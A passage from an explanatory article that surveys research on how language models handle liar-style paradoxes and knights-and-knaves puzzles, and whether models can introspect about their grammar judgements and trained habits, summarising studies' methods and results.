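*Phantom Paradoxes* compares such problems to the equation x = 2x − 3. Replacing the x on the right with 2x − 3 only produces a longer expression, and this can go on forever. But treating the equation as a condition x must satisfy gives x = 3.

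### Building truth up from "unknown"

The logician Alfred Tarski avoided the liar paradox by separating languages into levels. A speaker can call a sentence true only in a richer language than the sentence's own, so no sentence can be about its own truth.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objects that English has only one word "true", and that speakers often can't know which level of "true" they would need. Suppose John Dean claims that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's claim, but then each claim would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

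Kripke's alternative uses a single word "true" and builds up its meaning in rounds. He imagines someone learning the word from one rule, which is to call a sentence true when they would assert it and false when they would deny it.

1. At first the learner doesn't know whether "true" applies to any sentence, but can still judge sentences that don't contain the word, such as "Snow is white".
2. The rule then lets the learner assert "'Snow is white' is true".
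3. This settles further sentences. If a newspaper printed "Snow is white", the learner can assert "Some sentence in that newspaper is true" without checking the rest of the paper.
4. The learner continues until another round would settle nothing new.

A compound sentence can get a value before all its parts do, because one true part makes an "or" sentence true and one false part makes an "and" sentence false. Once assigned, a value never changes, and the process ends at a fixed point, like the word counts that matched their own sentences. A finite set of statements reaches this point in finitely many rounds. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a value at the fixed point.

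Neither the liar nor the truth-teller ever gets a truth value, so both are ungrounded. To tell them apart, Kripke lets the learner start by assuming a value. If the learner assumes that the truth-teller is true, or that it is false, they will never have to take the assumption back. They will have to take back either assumption about the liar, which makes it paradoxical.

Some sentences are ungrounded but have only one possible value. Kripke's example is a sentence claiming that either it or its own negation is true. It can only consistently be true, but the learner never assigns it a value, because determining either half of the "or" requires first knowing the value of the whole sentence. The statements by A, B and C are also ungrounded, with only one possible value.

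Circular statements can also be grounded, if facts outside the circle settle whether they are true. Suppose Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false, and Dean says the same about Nixon. If any of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's claim is false. If Nixon's other statements about Watergate are all false too, Dean's claim is true.

Outside facts can also turn an ordinary remark into a paradox. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of what Nixon says about it is false. This is normally easy to check. But if Nixon has said that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and half of Nixon's other statements about it are true, then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's wording or meaning can identify every paradoxical sentence. A language model that identifies paradoxes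 by their wording will therefore get some of them wrong.

### Knights and knaves

The most common tests of reasoning about circular truth are knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. In a puzzle from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

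If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, and both halves of his statement would be false. But an "if and only if" statement with two false halves is true, and a knave can't make a true statement. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

A speaker is a knight exactly when their statement is true, so this is the same kind of problem as the one with A, B and C. If an islander said it, "I am a knave" would be the liar sentence, and "I am a knight" would be the truth-teller sentence.

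*Phantom Paradoxes* cites benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that language models solve these puzzles unreliably. Those results are too old to describe the strongest current models. More recent papers often train models on the puzzles, because a program can generate as many as needed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing, with five to seven speakers each.

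*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) includes a failed attempt at a knights-and-knaves puzzle by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. Owen says that Penelope is a knight if and only if she is a knave, and Penelope says that Owen is not a knave. Owen's statement can't be true, so he is a knave. Penelope's statement is therefore false, and she is a knave too. The model correctly ruled out Penelope being both a knight and a knave, but it never concluded that Owen was lying. It started from the assumption that Penelope was a knight, inferred that Owen was one too, and answered that both were knights.

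Owen contradicts himself, but that doesn't make the puzzle a paradox. His statement is simply false, and the puzzle has a normal solution.

We can't tell from knights-and-knaves scores whether circularity makes the puzzles hard for a model. Every speaker makes a claim about someone on the island, so every puzzle contains a circle. A model may fail because of the circle, the number of speakers or the complexity of their statements.

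The puzzles also leave out problems that resemble the liar sentence, with no consistent solution, or the truth-teller sentence, with more than one. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses a generator that guarantees exactly one solution per puzzle, and the other datasets follow the same rule. A model could therefore score 100% on them without learning to recognise that a problem has no solution.

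### The same problem with and without the circle

Ji Ho Bae, the sole author of *Phantom Paradoxes*, separated circularity from difficulty by writing several versions of each problem. The central test uses 56 circular problems with four to six statements each and exactly one consistent solution. The model has to judge one of the statements. This is one of the problems, with its "grounded twin":

| Speaker | Circular problem | Grounded twin |
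|---|---|---|
| A | B is true. | FALSE |
| B | A is true or C is false, but not both. | A is true or C is false, but not both. |
| C | B is false and D is true. | TRUE and TRUE |
| D | C is true or A is true, or both. | C is true or FALSE |

In both versions, A and B are false and C and D are true. Bae made the twin by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution, which breaks the circle. A reader can solve the twin in two rounds, settling A and C in the first and B and D in the second. Working in rounds settles nothing in the circular version, but a short argument solves it. A and B must match, so B's statement can be consistent only if C is true, which makes B false and D true.

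A "constraint twin" states the same logical conditions without any statements about truth. It is a list of clauses such as "at least one of these holds: bit A equals 0, bit C equals 0, bit D equals 1". The twin of the example above has fourteen clauses.

The models had to choose one of four verdicts: true, false, underdetermined (the statement could be either) or inconsistent (no assignment satisfies all the conditions). The prompt defined all four, so a model that called a solvable problem inconsistent wasn't using the word loosely. Bae calls this mistake a phantom paradox.

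The prompt also told the models to use only the values true and false, which avoids a philosophical dispute about the liar. Many philosophers consider the liar neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that answer has trouble with "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which would make this sentence true. Others accept that the liar is both true and false. All of them could agree that the liar can't consistently be assigned exactly one of the two values, and the task only concerns whether such an assignment exists.

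### What the models answered

Bae tested four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the percentage of wrong "inconsistent" verdicts and then the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 71 | 13 |
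| Llama-3.2-11B | 55 | 44 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 83 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 1 | 5 | 64 | 98 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on circular problems than on their grounded twins (95% interval 25.9 to 36.2), and 36.4 points more often than on the constraint twins.

Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen each showed a difference of 11.6 points between circular and grounded problems, but for different reasons. Qwen rarely called anything inconsistent. Llama-3.2-11B often called even grounded problems inconsistent, and its difference could be due to chance.

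Size alone didn't prevent the mistake. Llama-3.3-70B solved 83% of the grounded twins, so it could follow this kind of statement, but it called more than half of the circular problems inconsistent. Qwen, which has about a ninth as many parameters, did so for only 13% of them.

### Is it the circle, the difficulty or the wording?

Every model gave each circular problem a higher probability per token than its grounded twin. The probabilities therefore don't support the alternative explanation that models make more mistakes on circular problems because they find the text improbable.

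Bae also compared the circular problems with grounded versions to which the model assigned about the same probability. The difference in "inconsistent" verdicts was 37.1 points. Most of this comparison repeats the first one, because in 159 of the 171 matches the most suitable control was the original grounded twin. For Qwen, the matching also covered only 12 of the 56 central problems.

The models solved fewer of the constraint twins than of the circular problems (18% against 32%), but they called far fewer of the twins "inconsistent". So the models don't call a problem inconsistent just because they can't solve it.

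The constraint twins aren't a remedy, however, because the models scored below the 25% they would get by choosing at random among the four verdicts. Their most common mistake was to call the answer underdetermined, so they had mostly replaced one wrong verdict with another. They also became worse at recognising real contradictions. On 36 further problems with no solution, they correctly answered "inconsistent" 64% of the time in the circular form and 16% in the constraint form.

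The effect does not depend on the word "true" either. A second wording replaced the statements with registers that are on or off, and the difference between circular problems and their grounded twins was 32.1 points, compared with 29.9 in the original wording. The models seem to respond to values that depend on one another in a circle, whether or not those values are truth values.

### Circular, or just ungrounded?

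All 56 circular problems in the main test are also ungrounded, so the results can't show whether circularity or ungroundedness matters. Dean and Nixon's claims show that circular sentences can be grounded when outside facts settle their truth, but the main test includes no problems of this kind.

Bae looked for an answer in a smaller set of 64 ordinary-language items. Some of its self-referential sentences are grounded, and others are ungrounded but have only one consistent truth value. Models judged the ungrounded ones "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often, which suggests that self-reference alone doesn't trigger the verdict.

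The result is weaker than it looks from that number. The difference was 37.5 points for sentences whose correct value is false but only 9.4 points for sentences whose correct value is true, and all of the 9.4 points came from Llama-3.2-11B.

The ungrounded false sentences have the form "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." The two claims contradict each other, so the sentence can't be true, but it can be false without contradiction, like Owen's statement about Penelope. Qwen correctly called every liar inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined, but it also called all eight of these sentences inconsistent. It apparently confused a statement that contradicts itself with a problem that has no solution.

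The other three models often made this mistake on grounded false sentences too, and Gemma called all eight of them inconsistent. Contradictory content can therefore lead a model to call a sentence inconsistent even when it contains no unsettled circle. In this small set, the effects of contradictory content and unsettled circles are hard to separate.

Another comparison supports the idea that groundedness matters. In 15 of the 56 circular problems, guessing and recomputing leads to the solution from any starting point. If the models were doing something like this, they should have found those problems much easier to recognise as consistent. They called them inconsistent slightly less often than the other 41 (43% against 55% for Llama-3.3-70B, for example), but every model except Llama-3.2-11B still called them inconsistent far more often than the grounded twins. Bae made this comparison after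 seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

### What happens inside the network

Bae also looked for the answer in the models' internal states before they had written anything. Bae used 128 simple claims about arithmetic, half of them true and half false, such as the false claim "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". Bae then subtracted each model's average internal state on the false claims from its average state on the true ones to get a "truth direction". The further a new state lies along this direction, the more it resembles the states for true claims.

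At the best layer of each network, this direction separated true from false arithmetic almost perfectly. Bae then applied it to the last token of the question in the logic problems. The results are AUC scores, the chance that a randomly chosen problem with the answer "true" lies further along the direction than one with the answer "false". A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Problem | AUC across the four models |
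|---|---|
| Grounded twins | 0.69–0.85 |
| Constraint twins | 0.52–0.60 |
| Circular problems | 0.44–0.51 |

Before the models began to write, the probe found some information in their networks about the answers to the grounded twins, but none for the circular problems. It also found little for the constraint twins, although the models rarely called those "inconsistent". Bae therefore proposes that the mistake occurs only when the values depend on one another and the model hasn't worked out the answer. Under those conditions, the model tends to report a contradiction.

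This explanation fits the averages, but it fits individual answers poorly. If a missing value helped cause the verdict, the signal should have been weaker on circular problems that a model called inconsistent than on those it didn't. It was weaker for Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, almost the same for Llama-3.2-11B, and stronger for Gemma. Bae didn't alter the internal states to see whether the verdicts would change, so there is no direct evidence that the missing value affects them.

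The probe may also have measured the wrong property. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) argues that a model represents "this is false" differently from "this can't be so", and it lists "this sentence is false" among its examples of language that can't describe a consistent state of affairs. A probe trained on arithmetic would detect only falsehood.

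Three of Bae's five predictions failed. One was that the last third of the network would keep revising its state more on circular problems, but the difference was close to zero. Another was that attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) would be more spread out, but it was very slightly less spread out. The third was that constraint twins would look like grounded twins internally, but on the truth direction they looked more like the circular problems.

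A classifier that combined several internal measurements could tell the circular sentence in a pair from the grounded one almost perfectly when it was trained and tested on the same model. When trained on three models and tested on the fourth, it scored 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.96 on Qwen, but 0.32 on Llama-3.2-11B and 0.05 on Gemma. A score of 0.05 means that it reversed the two types almost every time, so it had not learned a general sign of circularity.

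### Tests that reward the wrong rule

A model that calls every unsettled circle a contradiction is right about the liar, and would get full marks on a test containing only real paradoxes. The four models scored 64% on the 36 problems with no solution. But they also answered "inconsistent" 43% of the time on the 108 circular problems that did have solutions, so much of that 64% may come from a general tendency to answer "inconsistent".

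Knights-and-knaves puzzles have the opposite weakness, since every circle in them has a solution and a model that always assumes there is one will never be wrong on that point. A fair test needs both kinds of problem, along with truth-teller sentences and grounded versions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ParaSuite*, 2026) trained a model, ParadoxBreaker-7B, to handle paradoxes and report significant improvements on paradoxes and on general science and maths problems. According to Bae, the paper's benchmark tests whether models can identify and explain the contradictions in paradoxes. Having to explain the contradiction makes it harder for a model to succeed by always answering "paradox", but the benchmark still doesn't show whether the model would invent a contradiction for a problem that has none.

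For someone who needs the right answer, such as a lawyer with two policies that refer to each other, Bae suggests restating the rules as constraints and giving them to a separate solver program. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes how this works for knights and knaves puzzles. Each character becomes a true-or-false variable, each statement becomes a condition on those variables, and the solver checks the conditions. The language model would then only have to translate the rules correctly, but neither paper shows how reliably it would do this for real policies.

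### Would stronger models make the same mistake?

The behavioural result is fairly solid for these four models. The idea came from a pilot in which 10 of 16 answers to circular problems were "inconsistent", compared with 3 of 16 for grounded ones. Bae finalized the problems, measures and statistical tests before collecting any answers for the main study. Even with unreadable answers scored in the least favourable way, the difference was 30.8 points. But the study has a single author, and nobody else seems to have repeated it yet.

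Individual verdicts were unstable. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 gave the same verdict. The models always chose their most probable next token, which should have made their answers repeatable, but tiny rounding differences between batches can change a token and everything after it. The verdicts changed in both directions, and the difference between circular and grounded problems was 30.5 points in the rerun, compared with 27.3 for the same problems in batches. The average is therefore much more reliable than any single verdict.

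How much the models wrote may matter more. The prompt asked them to explain their reasoning briefly, and they could use up to 4,096 tokens. A problem with six statements has 64 possible assignments of true and false, and a model that keeps its explanation short has little room to check them or find a shortcut. Qwen, which tended to reason at length, had the best scores on all three versions and wrote most of the answers that reached the limit. Qwen is only one model and differs from the others in many ways, but its results suggest that longer reasoning could remove much of the effect.

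No one seems to have published a comparable test of the large reasoning models of 2026, on liar sentences or on circles that have a solution. These models can write enough to check 64 assignments, but they may answer without checking if they classify the sentences as a familiar paradox.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides some evidence of that habit from a different kind of problem. It tested models on ordinary riddles and on versions with no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the ordinary riddles correctly but only 30.1% of those without a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%, so not every strong model makes this mistake, and a high score on ordinary riddles doesn't show which ones do.

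## Do a model's judgements about language draw on the knowledge it writes with?

Five-year-olds who speak English can form plurals such as "two cats", but few of them could explain what a noun is. Schneider and Anastasopoulos use this example to distinguish the mostly implicit knowledge people speak with from the explicit knowledge in a grammar book. A language model may have both kinds, since it has learned to write grammatical English and has probably been trained on many explanations of English grammar.

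There are two ways a model could judge that "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" is ungrammatical. It could draw on its own probabilities, which make "are" more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". That would be a form of introspection, because the verdict would depend on the model's own tendencies. Or it could apply the general rule that the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet", as it might when marking a student's essay.

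Both methods lead to the same verdict, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy which one it used. Its mistakes are more informative. If a model often writes an ungrammatical construction and also calls it correct, the verdict may come from the habit. But another model trained on similar text may have the same habit and give the same verdict, so even a matching mistake doesn't show that a model used its own probabilities.

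### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assign to words. For example, the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" right after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method puts the same phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

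The study tested three small Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two last words (such as "arrow" and "interview" for "The archer released the ..."), judge single sentences, and pick the better of two sentences.

The direct method nearly always gave the best results. Prompts worked better when they contained both sentences of a pair rather than only one. The prompted and direct scores matched less closely as the task became less like predicting the next word.

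A small test in Mandarin had the opposite result. When prompted, GPT-3.5 picked the right sentence of a pair about 80% of the time, but it gave the right sentence the higher probability only 60% of the time.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a grammar question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. The model's probabilities may reflect the relevant knowledge even if it fails to use that knowledge when answering. Their results don't show where the answers come from. The models they tested were weak by current standards, and some of the mismatch between answers and probabilities may only reflect trouble with answering questions.

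### Comparing a model with its near-twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests whether a model's judgements about language come from the probabilities it assigns to text or from general knowledge of English. If they come from its own probabilities, they should predict those probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. Otherwise, they should predict both about equally well.

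The test needs two scores for each pair of sentences, one grammatical ($s_g$) and one ungrammatical ($s_u$). The direct score for model $A$ is the difference between its log probabilities for the two sentences:

$$D_A = \ln P_A(s_g) - \ln P_A(s_u)$$

The prompted score comes from a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the sentences numbered 1 and 2. Models often favour one number whatever the question, so the researchers ask twice. In prompt $p_1$ the grammatical sentence is number 1, and in $p_2$ it is number 2:

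$$M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{P_A(1 \mid p_1)}{P_A(2 \mid p_1)} + \ln\frac{P_A(2 \mid p_2)}{P_A(1 \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of .8 and "2" a probability of .2 for the first prompt, and .6 and .4 for the second. It gives "1" the higher probability both times, but by a wider margin when "1" is correct. The two logarithms are 1.39 and −0.41, so the score is 0.49, a mild preference for the grammatical sentence.

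The researchers then calculate how strongly $A$'s prompted scores correlate, across all the pairs, with $A$'s own direct scores and with those of its near-twin, $B$. The table shows an example with four pairs and invented numbers. Positive scores favour the grammatical sentence. The last two columns give two possible sets of prompted scores for $A$.

| Pair | A's direct score | B's direct score | A's verdicts, from its own probabilities | A's verdicts, from general knowledge |
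|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Correlation with A's direct scores | | | 1.00 | .95 |
| Correlation with B's direct scores | | | .86 | .95 |

The verdicts from general knowledge are correct for all four pairs. They correlate at .95 with $A$'s probabilities, although $A$ didn't use those probabilities to produce them, and they correlate just as well with $B$'s. The introspective verdicts are wrong about the fourth pair, where $A$ gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, and they predict $A$'s probabilities better than $B$'s. So a high correlation between a model's verdicts and its own probabilities is evidence of introspection only if it is higher than the correlation with its twin's probabilities.

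### What the comparison found

Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The most closely related were versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At each of two sizes, the researchers tested three versions trained on the same data in different orders, and a fourth made by averaging weights.

The study started with 1,048 pairs of sentences from a grammar benchmark and articles in a linguistics journal. The main analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a pair that every model judges the same way can't show anything specific to one model.

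All the models did better than chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, and the larger ones did better when prompted. But the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Their agreement was around .25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar judgements. For each of 4,000 texts, the models chose between two endings, such as "marriage" or "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. Half the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which have no correct ending. General knowledge is less useful for these texts, so any introspection should be easier to see.

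The table gives results for the OLMo models. The middle column is the average correlation between one model's verdicts and another OLMo model's probabilities, and the last column is the correlation between a model's verdicts and its own probabilities.

| Material | With another OLMo model's probabilities | With its own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | .145 | .134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | .362 | .363 |
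| Wikipedia sentences | .354 | .361 |
| News sentences | .395 | .398 |
| Nonsense sentences | .155 | .161 |
| Random words | .180 | .188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Five of the six slightly favour introspection, but they probably would even without introspection, because the middle column includes pairs of models of different sizes, which are less alike.

Across the 21 models, a model's verdicts predicted another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. Once Song, Hu and Mahowald adjusted for this similarity, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In the grammar experiment, the adjusted correlations between unrelated models were about .05 higher than a model's correlation with itself, which is the opposite of what introspection would produce. This difference disappeared among models with at least 70 billion parameters, but there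 was still no sign of introspection.

They conclude that models know grammar and can state that knowledge when asked, but that it is separate from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities. They suggest that *Looking Inward*, which tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, found otherwise because Binder and colleagues trained their models to make such predictions and didn't control for how similar the compared models were.

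### How much does a null result rule out?

The results rule out the simplest form of introspection, in which a model bases its judgements directly on the probabilities it assigns. The two would then correlate almost perfectly, but in the main grammar analysis the correlation never exceeded .25.

A weaker connection would be much harder to detect. Suppose $A$'s verdicts depend partly on its own probabilities and correlate with them at .15. If the near-twin's direct scores correlate with $A$'s at .95, and the verdicts have no other connection to the twin, the verdicts will correlate with the twin's scores at .15 × .95, or about .14. The advantage from introspection would be less than .01, about the size of the differences in the table. A closer twin makes the comparison fairer but also shrinks the advantage being measured.

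The wording of the prompts is another problem. Only three of the eight grammar prompts were about what the model itself would write, as in "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" The others were about English. A model asked whether a sentence is grammatical should apply the rules of English and ignore what it would write itself, so a lack of introspection there is hardly a failure. The main analysis averages over all eight prompts, which would dilute any effect limited to the three about the model.

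Low agreement between the two scores also doesn't prove that they come from different knowledge. A model could use the same grammatical knowledge for both tasks and still rank the pairs differently, because a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on its grammar. This effect of word frequency is one source of the generator-validator gap. This objection doesn't affect the comparison with the twin, because the twin has much the same preference for common words.

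Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that their result is null and that larger closed models might behave differently. Their method is hard to apply to those models because it requires probabilities that companies seldom provide.

### Judging sentences a model would rarely write

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, argues that prompted judgements can be a good measure of what a model knows about language even if they involve no introspection. His evidence comes from sentences whose truth depends on which word is emphasised. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend a book each, and gave away nothing else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, because a book is all the teacher got, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because the friend got one too.

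Both sentences are grammatical, so a model can't choose between them by looking for errors. It has to work out what the emphasis means and compare that with the situation.

Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind. Some depend on "only", and others on words such as "too" and "usually", on corrections, or on questions. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. He marked the emphasis in eight common ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested seventeen models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

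He scored each model by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, by having it choose between them, and by having it accept or reject each one separately. The models couldn't reason in writing in any of these tests. Even when they had to choose, he measured only the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "A" and "B".

Every model did better than chance when measured by sentence probability. The small models did worse when prompted, as in the earlier studies. But some of the larger ones did much better when prompted to choose between two sentences than their probabilities would suggest. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one version of the prompt and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. Larger models also did slightly better than chance with the context removed, so some pairs must have contained clues to the answer, but this accounts for only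 a small part of their success.

Pasternak suggests that the probabilities are less reliable because models seldom emphasise words in this way without a reason in the preceding text. When a model chooses between two finished sentences, the emphasis is already there, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write it. However, both sentences in a pair contain an emphasised word, so a general tendency to avoid capitals should lower both probabilities about equally. The explanation works only if this tendency varies from word to word.

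He didn't measure that variation, but he tested whether stranger formatting reduces the accuracy of the probabilities more than the accuracy of the choices, as it should if unusual formatting is the problem. He replaced the capitals and italics with ten random sets of symbols, producing sentences like "Lucy only %;#swam#;% yesterday".

Accuracy generally fell, and for nearly every model it fell less for choices than for probabilities. Choices significantly beat probabilities in five of the 34 combinations of model and choice prompt when the emphasis was ordinary, and in twelve when random symbols were used. Accuracy may have fallen less for choices partly because probabilities often started higher and had further to fall, but the difference remained when he adjusted for the starting scores. The accuracy of the models' verdicts on single sentences, already the weakest measure, dropped to around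 chance.

### A recipe or a form of understanding?

If models don't introspect when they judge sentences, Pasternak sees two ways to interpret their judgements. One is that their explicit knowledge of grammar might be factual, like knowing a bread recipe. In that case, accurate judgements would be weak evidence about the abilities a model uses to write.

The alternative is that the judgements draw on what the model uses to interpret text, while the probabilities reflect what it uses to produce text. Similarly, most people understand many words and constructions that they never use. Someone who never writes "whom" can usually tell what it means. On this view, the prompts measure something like comprehension, and a researcher needs both methods to describe what a model knows.

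The random symbols somewhat support the second interpretation. No grammar book explains what "%;#swam#;%" means, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer. But it could still have combined a learned fact about emphasis with a guess that the symbols mark it, and the experiment can't distinguish this from ordinary comprehension.

The two abilities also can't be completely separate in a language model, because it has to interpret the words so far to predict the next one, and it uses the same network for both. "Different knowledge" may therefore overstate what Song, Hu and Mahowald found. A model could use the same knowledge in different ways when it gives a verdict and when it assigns a probability, and neither study examined the networks' internals to check whether this happens.

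Pasternak compared how accurate the methods were. He didn't test for introspection, which would have meant checking whether a model's verdicts predicted its own probabilities better than a twin's. His results are a reason to take prompted judgements seriously, but they don't affect the null result.

### Analysing a language you have never written

Models can also do some of the work of a linguist. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) gave four models 120 newly written problems. They revised the paper in 2025 to include OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

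In one problem, the models had to draw a tree diagram of the sentence's structure for each reading of "Eliza wanted her cast out." Eliza may want a medical cast removed, or she may want some other woman expelled. Other problems involved recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same type. Others involved movement, as in "When do you think she will arrive?", where the diagram has to show that "when" belongs with "arrive".

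| Task | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a recursive sentence | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a sentence with movement | 93% | 20–27% |
| Say where a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

When asked whether a sentence was recursive, the three older models were right every time and o1 missed three of the thirty. But every sentence was recursive, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. The diagrams are much better evidence of skill.

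To test models on sound rules, Beguš and colleagues invented thirty languages of forty words each. One had words like "affo" and "pozzija", in which sounds such as *f* and *z* double between vowels. o1 gave this rule correctly. Llama 3.1's rule was that consonants double before a vowel, but the *h* in "hao" comes before a vowel and stays single.

They suspect that o1 did better because it reasons before answering, and suggest that it is moving towards the ability to analyse its own grammar, as linguists do when they consult their intuitions. The invented languages are a good reason to doubt that inference. No model had ever written in them, so o1 had no established habits to report. It found the rule in forty words that anyone could read, much as a linguist can describe a language they don't speak. Another model with the same skill would have done equally well given the same words.

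The ambiguous English sentences are a less clear case. To notice that "her cast out" has two meanings, a model has to understand the sentence, and it may use much of the same knowledge when it writes. But whether the sentence is ambiguous is a fact about English, and the model can answer correctly without knowing how likely it would be to write that sentence.

GPT-4o shows the opposite combination, fluent writing without much explicit knowledge. It did poorly overall on the questions Arčon and colleagues asked about the world's languages. In a sample of 100 languages with more complete records, its scores ranged from 25.4% for Maricopa, a Native American language, to 70.2% for Hebrew.

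The number of Wikipedia articles in a language predicted a model's score on that language better than the other seven predictors tested. GPT-4o also did better on areas of grammar that people mention more often online (a correlation of .72), although Llama 3.3 showed almost no such pattern. Both patterns are what we'd expect if the answers come from facts the models have read. But models presumably also write worse in languages with few Wikipedia articles, so comparing languages can't separate knowing about a language from being able to use it.

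English is more useful here, because GPT-4o writes it fluently. It still got 30% of the questions about English wrong. One of them was whether English has a small, average or large number of consonants, and most native English speakers would have to guess too.

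## Can a model say truly how it behaves and what it knows?

"I take risks with money" is true of some models and false of others. A tester can check whether it is true of a particular model by offering the model some bets and seeing what it chooses. The tester can also check claims like "My answer would have been an even number" and "I know who wrote that book" against what the model does.

### Describing a trained habit

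In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to have a habit, then asked them about it without showing them any examples of their own choices. Lindsey quotes one of the questions, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" A model trained to make risky choices answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to write insecure code could describe that too, according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

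Lindsey argues that a model trained on risky choices needs privileged access to report that it likes risk, because the question contains no record of those choices and the answer has to come from something training left in the network. But Binder and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a fact is introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data couldn't report it. By that standard the model has learned something true about itself without introspecting, since anyone who read a few hundred risky lottery choices could say that whoever made them likes risk. The model's report could still be useful to an auditor who has never seen the training data.

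Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made the habit harder to guess. As Lindsey describes it, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute of an option counted. The models then reported the weights accurately without observing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, general knowledge of how people or chatbots choose would not have helped. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) praise these controls in *Can LLMs Introspect?* but caution, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model, like a memorised fact, rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

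### Predicting a single answer

Binder and colleagues wanted to ask models for facts about themselves that their training data wouldn't reveal. They asked each model to predict a property of its reply to a hypothetical question, such as the reply's second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour making money. Asking for the reply itself would have been too easy, since the model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The models had to respond without reasoning in writing.

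Before they were trained on examples of their own behaviour, models predicted that behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Training it on about 30,000 examples raised this to 49.4% on types of prompt it hadn't trained on. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, to see whether it could predict that behaviour equally well.

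| Predictor | Llama 3.1 70B's answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, however, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model did.

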